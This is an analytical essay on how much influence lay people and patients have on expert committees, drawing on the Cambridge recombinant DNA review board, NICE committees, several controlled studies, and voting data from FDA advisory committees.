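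The board also wanted the federal government to extend NIH's guidelines to industry, pay for health monitoring and keep a register of people who worked with recombinant DNA. Krimsky explained that some harms might take years to appear, while the guidelines focused on short-term risks. A register would let researchers look for such harms later. The city had no power to enact these proposals.

Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed but had a reservation about the EK2 rule, which he thought was strict enough for P4 experiments. He doubted that any of the 12 other sites with NIH funding had adopted it. Hayes answered that NIH might later move some P4 experiments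 down to P3, and that the rule would cause researchers little trouble.

Some researchers found it more troublesome than he expected. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained to the provost that the city had forbidden work that he wanted to do and that NIH allowed. The next health commissioner was unsympathetic and suggested that a lack of suitably safe organisms was a reason to create some.

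### How far the case shows lay competence

The board spent 100 hours on one question. A committee that spends 20 minutes on each application would review 300 applications in that time. The board's members could learn the vocabulary once and use it for months, so their success is weak evidence about how well lay members would do on a committee that considers a new drug or a new virus at every meeting.

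Open conflict among the experts also helped. A member who doubted an assurance from Harvard could raise the doubt with a biologist who shared it, and no longer risked looking foolish for disagreeing with all scientists. The conflict was less useful for dangers that neither side raised. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored bioterrorism. An outsider might have thought of deliberate misuse, but the board's task was to consider laboratory safety, and its witnesses had come to argue about that.

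The board had no molecular biologists, so it could discuss the evidence without the people whose work was at stake. The board said in its report that, because its membership was broad, the fear that the universities would lose funds or researchers never became an issue. Insiders on a university committee would find that fear harder to ignore. The infectious disease doctor may still have had more influence than the other members on questions about how bacteria spread, and the unanimous finding doesn't show whether he did.

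The publicity was exceptional too. The hearings drew television crews and national attention, according to Distillations, a podcast on the history of science, and two Nobel laureates, James Watson and Paul Berg, wrote to the mayor. Leading scientists had a strong incentive to explain themselves clearly to a nurse and an engineer who could recommend stopping their work. Few would make that effort for the community member of a committee that meets every month.

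How independent the board looks depends on how its rules are compared with NIH's. Time and The Harvard Crimson described them as only slightly stricter, and if so, a board that simply deferred to NIH would have reached a similar result. Park and Thacher call them significantly stricter. The board agreed with NIH on the main question, whether P3 research could proceed. The EK2 rule is clearer evidence of its independence, since even Meselson, who supported the research, thought the rule excessive.

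The board probably changed the city's decision. The council had split 5–4 over the pause in July, but in February it voted 9–0 for the ordinance. Vellucci voted for it only after his proposal for a complete ban had failed, and he filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Some councillors might have allowed the research even without the board. Barbara Ackermann, who steered the proposals through the council, said that the city could not stop the research and that scientists would work in their basements if it were banned. The board's influence on the safeguards is clearer, since the council copied them from the board's report.

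The decision to allow the research looks right in hindsight. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA in the 50 years since, so a permanent ban would have sacrificed a great deal for little benefit. But this was a single choice between allowing the research and stopping it, and a board choosing at random would have had an even chance of being right, so the members' questions are better evidence of their competence than the result is.

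Park and Thacher admired the board but thought its question was too narrow, because it left out who would profit from genetic engineering and what alternatives society was neglecting. The board acknowledged that the controversy raised philosophical issues beyond its task, and said scientists should not settle them alone.

### What the city committees did next

The new Cambridge Biohazards Committee had the power to review every proposal and inspect laboratories. None of its members had served on the citizens' board, so in December 1977 it had to ask former board members what its role should be (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). Hayes advised it to inspect laboratories, keep in touch with researchers and occasionally sit in on the universities' own committees. Krimsky wanted it to promote safety training and explain the research to the public.

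Interest then faded. Scheffler found that by the spring of 1979 the committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce the rules. The city had also repealed those rules by accident in 1978. The mistake was discovered in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. The city manager revived the committee but told it "not to obstruct" the industry.

The city also reconvened the review board to consider Biogen's plans. Its members asked about matters that NIH's guidelines barely covered, including the surrounding sewers. Some were wooden pipes more than a century old that leaked into basements, and Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste on site. One member asked whether the land was zoned for such research. This was useful local knowledge, although the member also sat on a city agency that had helped arrange a $4.5 million loan for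 Biogen.

The resulting 1981 ordinance required companies to pay for safety measures and accept annual inspections. Biogen had objected to annual reviews of its permit, and the city dropped them. In 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink while the company was seeking permission for a larger plant. Biogen's president had to answer pointed questions from city officials, but the plant opened in 1983.

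In Boston, across the river, hundreds of residents attended hearings in 1981 after another company, the Genetics Institute, planned a laboratory near their homes. A neighbourhood committee wanted the city to monitor the sewers of every laboratory working with recombinant DNA, and to keep companies out until they fully complied with the new rules. After lobbying by the city's biomedical researchers, Boston adopted rules much closer to Cambridge's. When Boston University proposed a laboratory for dangerous pathogens in 2003, neighbours again objected, and their opposition delayed the project by several years.

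Scheffler argues that biotechnology companies came to value local regulation because it made public opposition more predictable. Lenders even asked the Cambridge committee for proof that it had approved a company. The committee still exists as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, and 130 companies hold permits in the city. Companies may be satisfied because the rules are sensible and clear or because they require little, and the number of permits doesn't show which.

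The Cambridge Public Health Department now recommends a more modest role for community representatives on institutions' own committees than the 1976 board had. It advises them not to "get lost in the science", since most lack the training to challenge scientists on technical grounds and should not feel they have to. Instead, it advises them to look for signs that a laboratory takes safety seriously. They might ask a scientist to walk them through the procedure, or ask what happens in a power cut, whether the laboratory records near-spills, and why staff are leaving. Representatives with no training in biology can often tell whether the answers are precise or vague.

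The department also suggests checking whether anyone else on the committee is asking detailed questions. If nobody is, the representative has reason to worry but may not know which technical question to ask. In that situation, the 1976 board could have called another witness.

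## Lay members and patients on guideline and treatment appraisal committees

In Cambridge, residents made the decision and most of the witnesses were scientists. At England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), some lay people are full committee members. Others, whom NICE calls patient experts, give evidence about living with a disease but have no vote.

### Guidelines and appraisals

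NICE's guideline committees advise doctors and nurses on how to treat a condition. According to NICE's *Decision-making committees*, a committee set up for one guideline usually has 13 to 15 members, including at least two lay members. These are usually patients, carers or people from patients' organisations. Lay members have the same status as the clinicians, and the chair must make sure contributions are balanced. But two lay members on a committee of 15 hold only 13% of the seats, while lay people hold at least a third on British research ethics committees.

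Appraisal committees decide whether the health service should pay for a treatment, often a new drug. US drug advisory committees vote on a different kind of question, such as whether a drug should be on the market. When an appraisal committee recommends a treatment, the health service normally has to fund it within three months, according to NICE's manual (2022, last updated March 2026). Guidelines carry no such obligation, so patients and manufacturers have more to gain or lose from an appraisal.

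Appraisal committees also have lay members, who take a general view of each disease under appraisal and are meant to draw the committee's attention to what patients have told it. A patient expert gives evidence about one disease, first in a written statement and then in the public part of the meeting. The committee later discusses that evidence in a closed session.

Canada's drug committees connect the two roles more closely. According to *(Re)defining legitimacy in Canadian drug assessment policy?*, lay members there summarise patient groups' submissions, present them to the meeting, and then deliberate and vote. The person presenting a patient's argument can therefore vote on it, but the committee does not hear it from the patient directly.

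### Who chose the outcomes

Early in its work, a guideline committee chooses the health outcomes by which it will compare treatments. A cancer committee might compare two courses of radiotherapy by how long patients live, how much pain they have, or whether they can keep working. NICE's technical team, which reviews research for the committee, then looks for studies that measured those outcomes. If nobody suggests the ability to work as an outcome, the committee may never see evidence about it, however strongly its lay members feel about it later.

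*Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection* (Biggane, Young and colleagues, 2022) examined how committees made this choice. In 2017 and 2018 the lead researcher spent about 230 hours at 18 meetings of five guideline committees, three planning workshops and a training day for lay members. Most of that time was spent with two committees, one on cancer and one on obstetrics. The team also interviewed 14 lay members, two health professionals and two chairs. One team member worked for the NICE programme that supports lay members, though the findings are not favourable to NICE.

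The technical team had the most say over outcomes. It drafted a plan for each search and asked the committee to comment. Andrew, who chaired the obstetrics committee (all names are pseudonyms), thought the technical team had the most influence on these plans, followed by clinicians who specialised in the subject. He said lay members joined in the later discussion. In the meetings, lay members rarely spoke about outcomes.

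At the training day, NICE staff told lay members that planning the searches was a good opportunity to suggest outcomes that patients care about. The lay members took notes, but none of those interviewed said that training had affected their part in choosing outcomes, and most did not mention outcomes as something they wanted to be involved in. Only Frances, a senior employee of a patient charity, remembered learning about choosing outcomes, and she still described it as a "system the technical team would go through".

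Whether patients care more about pain or about an extra month of life is partly a question of values, so these lay members were deferring on the kind of question they were there to help answer. Their view is understandable, since the outcomes reached them in a technical document that somebody else had written.

They also had to make the choice before they understood the process. Grace, a carer, said it took her "a good 9 months" to understand how the committee worked. Later, when members asked for different evidence, the technical team usually lacked the time and staff to search again. Joan, a patient on another committee, recalled that NICE rejected a request for a further review because the committee had already agreed the search terms.

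Many clinicians were just as quiet at first. On the cancer committee, several who had said little in earlier meetings became animated in the fifth, when the discussion turned to evidence and they knew each other better. Cecilia, a health professional on the obstetrics committee, said that people took silence for agreement when it could mean "I am not really sure what is going on". Being lay therefore does not fully explain lay members' early silence. But the silence probably disadvantaged the patients more, because clinicians with relevant expertise did comment on the search plans.

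Technical language was a more lasting obstacle for lay members. The cancer committee, for example, considered the best "dose and fractionation schedule", meaning how much radiation to give and how to divide it into sessions. Joan said that half the time she had no idea what people were talking about.

Lay members who worked for patient charities coped much better. Lisa, who held a senior post at a national charity, suggested outcomes in early meetings, including side effects of the treatments under review. She said she would have been lost without the detailed knowledge she had gained from her job. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes similar results from an older English guideline programme. Individual patients spoke infrequently and mostly about patient education, and the groups did not act on what they said. A patient advocate who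 was used to talking with health professionals spoke confidently.

Recruiting charity staff would therefore make lay members more active. Somebody like Lisa may also know what hundreds of patients think, while Joan mainly knows her own experience. But lay people can lose their fresh view when they gain expertise, as one New Zealand lay member warned.

### The committee on newborn care

The obstetrics committee was writing about babies who typically needed urgent intensive care, and its lay members were relatives who had cared for such babies. Clinicians asked each other questions but rarely asked the lay members for their opinions. They often spoke of their duty of care to the patient. Cecilia explained that this duty is sometimes "independent of what the proxy might believe", where the proxy is the relative who speaks for the baby.

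Her point makes sense at a bedside, where a parent may want something that would harm the child, but it is less convincing on a committee. The lay members were not deciding for their own babies, and they had seen what happens to such a child after intensive care, which a hospital doctor may not have.

At the committee's fourth meeting, Ruth, one of the lay members, said that they could not contribute as people might expect because they did not understand the terminology or the review process. A health professional answered that it was "very difficult" to discuss the subject in other terms, and the others nodded.

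During the same meeting, a clinician called Doug argued that the outcomes had to be clinically important and not heal with time. He added that "lay members won't know about those, they don't care". Other clinicians murmured agreement, and the lay members stayed silent. The chair then asked Jennifer, another lay member, what she thought. She suggested an outcome in everyday words, and a health professional supplied the clinical term for it. Her answer showed that Doug was wrong about at least one lay member, but the committee would not have heard it if the chair hadn't asked her.

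Jennifer did not think she should recommend treatments. She saw her job as making sure that the committee's decisions made sense and that "we are playing by the rules". Cambridge's health department advises community representatives to approach their role in a similar way.

Biggane and colleagues describe four cases in which lay members influenced the choice of outcomes, including Jennifer's and Lisa's. In a third, Joan interrupted a clinician who had called a procedure "just a simple test". When a member of the technical team asked her to explain, she described in graphic detail what the procedure was like. She believed that her description helped the staff choose their search terms, though the only evidence for this is her own interview.

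The fourth case is the closest to a decisive intervention. The cancer committee's clinicians disagreed about whether to look for evidence on ways patients could manage their own condition. The chair asked Richard, a patient who seldom spoke unless invited, and he explained how such methods had helped people like him. After some questions the committee decided to include them, and staff then chose outcomes to match. As with the Cambridge board, disagreement among the experts gave a lay member a chance to influence the decision. The committee might have reached the same decision without him, but some clinicians had been completely opposed.

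In three of the four cases, somebody asked a lay member to speak or say more. Asking takes almost no effort, but it leaves the chair in control of when lay members have influence, and a chair who shared Doug's opinion would not have asked.

### Patients as witnesses

Hashem, Calnan and Brown followed three drugs through appraisal between 2012 and 2014 for *Decision making in NICE single technological appraisals* (2017). They observed nine committee meetings, including the closed sessions, and did 41 interviews. Only three of the interviewees were patient experts, one for each drug.

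Two of the three felt their presence had made little difference. One had been interrupted while speaking about surgery and said that "we weren't needed there". The other, who had returned for a second meeting, faced few questions and did not think she had added anything. These are only two people, but patient experts had made similar complaints in an earlier NICE survey. Some felt intimidated and said that how much they could contribute depended largely on the chair.

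The third patient expert had a much better experience and thought that the committee had listened. She described her disease and her recovery on the drug in terms that suited its members, who found her account compelling. She realised, though, that she was not a typical patient, because she was young, confident and knew a lot about the condition, and she wondered afterwards whether an older person should have gone instead. Lay people in health service planning face the same dilemma, because the confidence and knowledge that help them to be heard also make them less typical of patients.

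Committee members wanted patient experts to meet standards that are hard to meet together. One complained of "impassioned pleas" from people who had never taken the drug. Several distrusted patients who came through patient groups, because drug companies fund some of these groups. But few people have taken a new drug, and patient groups are among the easiest places to find them. Some members thought that patients cared only about getting the drug and not about what else the health service could do with the money. Others worried that moving accounts made it hard for them to stay neutral.

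How much a patient expert could achieve depended partly on the drug's price. One of the three drugs was far too expensive, and the committee rejected it after two meetings. The other two were closer to the limit. Appraisal committees compare a drug's extra cost with the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it provides, where one QALY is equivalent to a year in full health. Suppose a health service will pay up to £30,000 per QALY. A drug that costs £20,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.6 QALYs costs about £33,300 per QALY, which is over the limit. If a patient convinces the committee that the trials missed a benefit worth another 0.1 QALYs, the figure falls to about £28,600. But a drug that costs £150,000 more would have to add five QALYs, and testimony is unlikely to make up that difference.

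In one appraisal, the committee had doubts about the company's model of patients' quality of life. The chair argued for accepting the model more readily, even though the case was not entirely clear, to reflect a patient expert's compelling arguments. The testimony therefore affected how strictly the committee treated the economic evidence.

### What the published guidance shows

Gentilini and Rana (2025), in *Do Patient Contributions Matter*, looked for patients' arguments in the guidance NICE published from ten appraisals of drugs for very rare diseases, completed between January 2022 and September 2023. They found 475 separate contributions in the written submissions from patient organisations and their experts, and grouped them into themes. About 42% of the themes matched something in the final guidance and 52% did not. The share that the committee explicitly considered ranged from 9%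 to 73% across appraisals.

These figures are a poor guide to influence. NICE recommended all ten drugs, so the comparison does not show whether patients' arguments ever turned a refusal into an approval. A committee may also cite an argument that it has rejected. In one closed session that Hashem and colleagues observed, the chair did not think a drug was innovative but still wanted to mention that a charity had called it "ground breaking", so that nobody could accuse the committee of ignoring the patient experts. A researcher who read only the guidance could have counted the mention as a success for the charity.

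*From Listening To Lift Off* (Rasburn, Crosbie and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of how NICE involves patients. In 2023 an independent consultant interviewed 19 NICE staff and 13 outsiders and surveyed 83 patient organisations and contributors. Respondents approved of having lay members as equals on every appraisal committee, but the review also called for a stronger lay role. NICE employees wrote the summary, which makes the criticism more believable than the praise.

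Small patient groups had also told NICE that appraisals demanded too much of them. *Innovating Patient Involvement In Health Technology Assessments* (Livingstone, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which NICE surveyed patients directly and gave the answers to its committees. A survey can include people who would never speak at a meeting, so a committee would rely less on one confident young patient. However, the patients surveyed aren't there to correct a committee member who misunderstands their answers.

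### The arguments a Dutch committee took up

In *Necessity under construction*, Kleinhout-Vliek, de Bont and Boer (2021) traced individual arguments through the meetings of a similar Dutch committee, which has eight to ten outside experts and advises the health minister on what basic insurance should cover. They started with a list of 20 kinds of argument for calling a treatment necessary, marked each one wherever it appeared in the documents and recordings for two decisions, and interviewed 13 committee members and staff.

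When the committee considered eculizumab, a very expensive drug for rare diseases, it heard from a patient, a patient's mother and a doctor. They argued that covering the drug was a matter of justice and would be best for society, but no committee member mentioned either point afterwards. The mother also described how life had changed for her one-year-old daughter. A long silence followed, and many members thanked the speakers. One member later repeated the appeal to compassion, but the committee did not discuss it.

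Members defended this reserve in interviews. One compared the committee to generals, who decide where bombs will fall and "should not see the mess it creates". The comparison is ugly, but the argument behind it is serious. Money spent on this child is not available for other patients, who are not in the room to describe their lives, and a committee that gave in to whoever was present would treat them unfairly.

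The committee nevertheless advised the minister to keep paying for eculizumab, as long as research continued into when patients could safely stop taking it. Patient organisations and doctors had started this research, hoping to make treatment shorter and cheaper, and it dominated the committee's discussion. The patients' side therefore seems to have influenced the committee more by offering a practical way to reduce the cost than by what the family said about justice or compassion.

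An argument can also have an effect without anyone repeating it. Committee members did not mention the severity of the disease or the cost to each patient either, although staff had presented both as official criteria and members said that this presentation steered their discussion. Some also said that the patients' presence forced them to explain their decisions well. That may be true, but they could also have said it out of politeness. The members had already discussed the papers in a closed meeting before hearing from the patients.

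In the other decision, on replacing young people's missing front teeth, a committee member appealed to compassion, comparing the treatment with contraception for teenagers whose parents might not help them. This suggests that the committee did not object to compassion itself. It may have found such an argument easier to accept from a colleague with nothing to gain, but two cases that differed in many other ways cannot establish this.

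### Two panels for one guideline

None of these studies shows what a committee would have done without its patients. In *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development*, Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues (2018) tried to find out by running two panels in parallel. The American Academy of Neurology was planning a guideline on a brain scan that detects amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. Each panel had eight members and spent a day in July 2016 drafting the questions the guideline would answer.

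One panel included a person with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems short of dementia), that person's spouse, the spouse of someone with dementia, and an advocate from the Alzheimer's Association. On the other panel, doctors with no special knowledge of the subject took these four places. The researchers assigned the doctors to panels at random after everyone had trained together.

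| | Panel with patient representatives | Panel of doctors only |
|---|---|---|
| Length of meeting | 4 hours 11 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| Main questions drafted | 8 | 4, each covering several groups of patients |
| Words spoken by patient representatives, or by the non-expert doctors | 14% | 14% |
| Outcome for people without dementia | Cognitive impairment after 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 years | Accurate diagnosis of later Alzheimer's dementia |
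| Speed of decline as an outcome | Yes | No |
| Plain-language versions of the questions | Drafted | Forgotten |

The difference in outcomes fits what the patient told the panel: "I've got to plan my life based on what you can tell me." Someone deciding when to retire or sell a house needs to know how soon the illness will get worse, and the patient cared less about which type of dementia it would be. The doctors on that panel also helped set the time points, so the patients were not solely responsible for them.

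The two panels agreed on much else, including most of the benefits and harms of the scan. On some points the doctors-only panel did more for patients. It suggested a tool to help patients and doctors decide together and made quality of life after a scan part of a formal question, while the other panel did neither.

Patient representatives held half the seats on their panel but spoke only 14% of the words. On the other panel, doctors without special knowledge of the subject spoke just as little. On each panel, four people with relevant expertise or a leading role did more than 80% of the talking. Lack of expertise in the subject may therefore explain the patients' small share better than their lack of a medical degree. The patients also seem to have had more influence than that share suggests, since the panel adopted outcomes that matched what they had said.

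The experiment is weaker than its random assignment suggests. Randomisation made the two groups of doctors comparable on average, but there was only one panel of each kind, and two panels made up entirely of doctors would also have drafted different questions. Armstrong and colleagues would have needed several panels of each kind to separate the effect of patients from ordinary variation. Everyone also knew the purpose of the study, and the researcher who first analysed the transcripts knew which panel was which and had an interest in patient engagement.

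Doctor-only panels are a realistic comparison, since only 8% of American guideline developers required patients on their panels, according to a survey the same researchers cite. *Patient involvement in the development of clinical practice guidelines in Germany* (Pfisterer-Heise, Orduhan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study in which 58% of the more rigorous German guidelines had included a patient. Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment on many guidelines, but few have tried anything similar. *How to identify, incorporate and report patient preferences in clinical guidelines* (Kim, Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) found 16 studies on the subject published since 2010, too few to show which approach works best.

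### A randomised trial in Quebec

Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014) studied more than one group of each kind in *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement*. A health authority in the Abitibi-Témiscamingue region of Quebec required its six local health centres to choose priorities for improving chronic disease care. The centres chose from 37 quality measures, such as how soon patients could get an appointment. Their choices went into their contracts with the authority, so the decisions were real.

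83 patients from all six communities attended a one-day meeting, where they discussed their experiences, learned about local services and each voted for five priorities. The researchers then randomly assigned three communities to involve patients. In those three, professionals saw how the patients had voted and spent two days agreeing on priorities with five or six of those patients. In the other three, professionals deliberated for two days without patients and without seeing the votes.

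The main result was the correlation between patients' and professionals' rankings of the 37 measures, where 0 means no agreement and 1 perfect agreement. It rose from 0.27 to 0.69 where the two groups worked together, and from 0.18 to 0.19 where they did not. The researchers report a difference of 41 percentage points between these increases, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 58.

Both patients and professionals changed their priorities, so patients deferring to professionals can explain only part of the increase in agreement. Patients initially valued respect and empathy, which professionals did not support, and then moved away from it. No professional in the comparison communities chose quick appointments, the patients' second most important priority, but professionals who worked with patients moved towards them. The joint groups also gave more weight to helping patients look after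 themselves, and less to reducing emergency visits and to the technical quality of care for single diseases.

This is some of the best evidence that patients can change what professionals decide, but it comes from only six communities. Six communities can be divided into two groups of three in at most 20 ways. Even if all three communities with patients did better than all three without, chance alone would produce so clear a result, in one direction or the other, at least one time in ten. The reported probability of below 1% therefore depends on the statistical model as well as on the random assignment.

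The trial also can't separate the effect of meeting patients from the effect of seeing their votes. A third group, in which professionals saw the votes but met no patients, would have shown whether a cheaper survey works as well. Involving patients raised the cost of the process by 17%, an average of $9,427 per community, and reaching agreement took about 10% longer.

For a companion study of the process, Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014) filmed 14 one-day meetings and had two observers take notes. They attribute differences in patients' influence to credibility, legitimacy and power. Patients gained credibility from their own experience, the preparation day and data about their community. Balanced recruitment and the chance to draw on each other's experiences made them more legitimate. Small groups and a skilled moderator reduced the professionals' advantage in power. These explanations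 are plausible, but every community that involved patients received the whole package, so the trial does not show which parts were necessary.

In Quebec, patients made up more than a quarter of the people in the joint meetings, received $100 a day and had already spent a day discussing the subject with other patients. They also worked in small communities with strong support from the health authority. Ordinary committees rarely offer these conditions. Boivin and colleagues note that one or two patients commonly join a committee chaired by a professional, without any structured preparation.

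Nobody knows whether care improved as a result. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, a systematic review, rates a Canadian trial of this design as the most rigorous study it found, but adds that the researchers could not assess whether local officials would carry out the recommendations. The patients' task was also easier than a NICE committee's. Experts had already cut 1,489 measures to a short list, which changed only slightly after a group of patients and professionals tested it. The patients decided which of the remaining measures mattered most, but did not have to judge whether the evidence behind them was sound.

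## Consumer and patient representatives on US drug advisory committees

Unlike the patients in Quebec, consumer and patient representatives on US drug advisory committees have to judge scientific evidence, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks them to vote alongside scientists on whether a drug works and is safe enough to sell. These committees are also far better documented than most, because they meet in public and the FDA posts a full transcript, often 300 to 500 pages long, that includes each member's vote.

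### How the committees advise the agency

FDA staff review every new drug. The agency also consults an outside committee on some of them, usually those that need specialised knowledge or a quick decision. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) puts the share at about half.

The agency posts briefing documents online before the meeting, which usually lasts a day. At the meeting, FDA staff and the drug's maker present their analyses, members of the public can speak, and the committee discusses two to six questions from the agency and votes on some of them (Urfalino and Costa, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, 2010). A typical question is whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks (Harvard Gazette, *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings*, 2025). Members answer yes or no, or abstain.

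Patients also speak at the public hearing. At meetings about new drugs or new uses between 2015 and 2023, patients and family members made up 48% of speakers, and most speakers supported approval, according to HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval*. Representatives who favor approval will therefore often repeat what the committee has just heard, and those who oppose it may have to say so in front of patients who want the drug.

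The FDA does not have to follow its advisory committees' votes. Joseph Daval examined 298 recommendations from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched 262 (88%), the Harvard Gazette reports. This agreement doesn't show that the agency was following its advisers, since the agency and the committees had seen the same evidence. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that when they disagreed, the agency was more likely than the committee to favour approval. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), an earlier study covering 2008 to 2015, reports the opposite tendency, perhaps because it covered different years and included medical devices.

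### Who fills the consumer and patient seats

Federal law gives each drug committee a consumer representative, who provides the general public's perspective. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) explains that since 1991 the FDA has also appointed patient representatives, who speak for patients and carers affected by the disease under discussion. Both can vote, unlike patient experts at NICE. A timeline in FDLI's *Patient Input in Medical Product* (2019) shows that patient representatives gained this right some time after the first one took a seat. Committees also have an industry representative, who cannot vote.

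Kanter and Mankowitz studied 234 meetings held between 2013 and 2022 that included votes. 39 people filled the consumer seat at 224 of these meetings, while 98 people filled the patient seat at 233. A consumer representative therefore attended about six meetings on average and a patient representative between two and three, so consumer representatives had more time to learn how the committees worked.

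These representatives are not always strictly lay members. The Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition (2023) complained in a letter that the FDA had given consumer seats to health professionals and people with industry ties, including the lead medical writer at a company that works for drug manufacturers. Other groups told the agency that many consumer seats were vacant or went to people with ties to academia, industry or patient groups, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*. Judging from Kanter and Mankowitz's figures, vacancies rarely left a meeting without a consumer representative, but the complaint about who fills the seats is harder to dismiss.

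Kanter and Mankowitz found that 38% of meetings included a consumer or patient representative who was active in an organisation that drug companies help to fund. At 11% of meetings, that funding came from the company whose drug was under review. Both figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers assumed that an organisation had no drug company donors if they could not find any.

Drug companies have also complained about the seats. In 2024 the FDA rejected Lykos Therapeutics' MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. BioPharma Dive reports that the company later asked for every committee to include a patient or carer with experience of the disease, separate from the consumer representative. Nearly every meeting already had a patient representative, so Lykos was presumably asking for one whose experience more closely matched the disease under discussion.

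### How their votes differ from scientists' votes

Two large studies compare the votes of consumer and patient representatives with those of scientific members. Both find that consumer representatives and patient representatives lean in opposite directions.

The Searle Civil Justice Institute, part of George Mason University's law school, collected 5,719 votes from 316 meetings between 1997 and 2012. It mainly examined whether members with financial ties to drug companies were more likely to vote for approval.

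| Share of votes in favour of approval | Scientific members | Consumer representatives | Patient representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members without a financial conflict | 62.6% | 55.9% | 68.2% |
| Members with a financial conflict | 64.2% | 69.0% | 85.7% |

The institute reports that, after adjusting for other factors, consumer representatives were 22% less likely than scientists to vote for approval, and patient representatives 34% more likely. These percentages probably refer to odds, so the differences in approval rates are smaller than they sound. If scientists vote for approval 63% of the time, their odds are 0.63/0.37, or about 1.7. Reducing those odds by 22% gives an approval rate of 57%, and raising them by 34% gives 70%. Both results are close to the rates in the table, so each group differs from the scientists by about six or seven percentage points.

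The rates for representatives with conflicts are less reliable because these representatives held only 6% of the conflicts in the sample. Lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline sat on the institute's board, which is a reason for caution about its finding that conflicts made little difference overall. But drug companies had no obvious stake in the comparison between consumer representatives and scientists.

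*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. The institute must have counted many of the same votes, so the two studies are not independent. Consumer representatives were 8.6 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar members to vote yes, while patient representatives were 5.5 points more likely. Consumer representatives were also about five points less likely to agree with the majority of those before them in the seating order.

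It makes sense that patient and consumer representatives differ, since a patient with few treatments may accept more risk for a chance of improvement, while a consumer representative is thinking about everyone who might take the drug. But the differences are modest, and on most questions representatives and scientists seem to have drawn the same conclusion from the evidence.

### How often two votes could change a recommendation

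Neither study reports how often consumer and patient representatives decided the majority, and Daval's study of FDA decisions did not separate their votes from those of the experts. These representatives probably seldom decided it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* gives a median of 15 members per meeting, so one consumer and one patient representative together have about 13% of the votes. Only three of its 88 recommendations were ties.

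Urfalino and Costa recorded the margins of 38 votes by six committees between January 2005 and July 2007. Five of these votes had margins of three or less. If both representatives had been on the winning side and had switched, they would have reversed these five results, or 13% of the total, and could have produced ties in three more. This is an upper limit for two members, since they would often have been on the losing side or on opposite sides.

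Replacing a representative with a scientist would probably change far fewer results. Suppose a single vote decides 5% of recommendations, and in 6% of cases a consumer representative votes differently from the scientist who would otherwise have had the seat. Replacing the representative would then change three recommendations in 1,000. The real figure could be several times higher, because people with similar approval rates can still disagree about particular drugs, especially when the evidence is unclear, but it is probably still well below one in 50.

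Researchers could easily improve on this estimate. The Searle Civil Justice Institute removed the votes of all members with conflicts from its data and found that this changed five recommendations. Doing the same with consumer and patient representatives would show how often their votes had changed a recommendation, but not how often they had persuaded a scientist. As Kanter and Mankowitz point out, the FDA says a member's main impact comes from contributing to the discussion.

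### A close vote on a children's arthritis drug

In November 2006 a committee considered whether the available data showed that Celebrex, a painkiller, was safe for children with juvenile rheumatoid arthritis. Eight members voted no, seven voted yes and one abstained. Urfalino and Costa reproduce the roll call, which lists the members by name but does not identify the consumer or patient representatives. Only two of the 16, Deborah Dokken and Arthur Levin, did not have the title of doctor. They are most likely to be the lay members, though a consumer representative can also have a doctorate.

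Dokken and Levin both voted no, as did six doctors. On the official count, if any one of these eight had voted yes, the committee would have found the drug safe by eight votes to seven.

But the official count was questionable. Members voted aloud and in turn, and some added conditions. Four of the seven who voted yes said they meant only for short-term use, which was all the trial had covered. Another member, Dr Morris, asked whether he could vote yes for the short term and no for the long term. The chair told him to choose, and he said no. Urfalino and Costa argue that if the chair had made the other four choose too, the result would have been 12 to three against. Dokken's and Levin's votes would then not have affected the outcome.

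Dokken and Levin might have been following the majority, since three of the four members who voted before Dokken voted no. However, the last five members all voted yes when the count was already eight to two against. Their votes could no longer produce a majority for yes, which may have made it easier to disagree.

### From voting in turn to voting at once

The FDA stopped committees from voting in turn in July 2007. Members now vote simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later with electronic devices, and then explain their votes. In its guidance on the change, the FDA mentioned concerns that voting in turn could compromise the result, partly because early votes might influence later ones, especially in front of a passionate audience. The agency rejected secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion.

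Some members adjusted their answers to fit the others. At a 2003 meeting on the lung drug Ariflo, one member thought everybody should be answering no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". The transcript would not show whether anyone else did this without saying so.

Urfalino and Costa nevertheless doubt that conformity explains most of the agreement on these committees. In their sample, the share of votes that were unanimous fell from 45% (17 of 38) before the change to 36% (30 of 83) afterwards. The share in which at least 75% but not all of the members agreed rose from 24% to 35%, so the total with strong agreement barely changed, from 69% to 71%. They think that experts mostly agreed because the evidence favored one answer, and that a few undecided members joined them.

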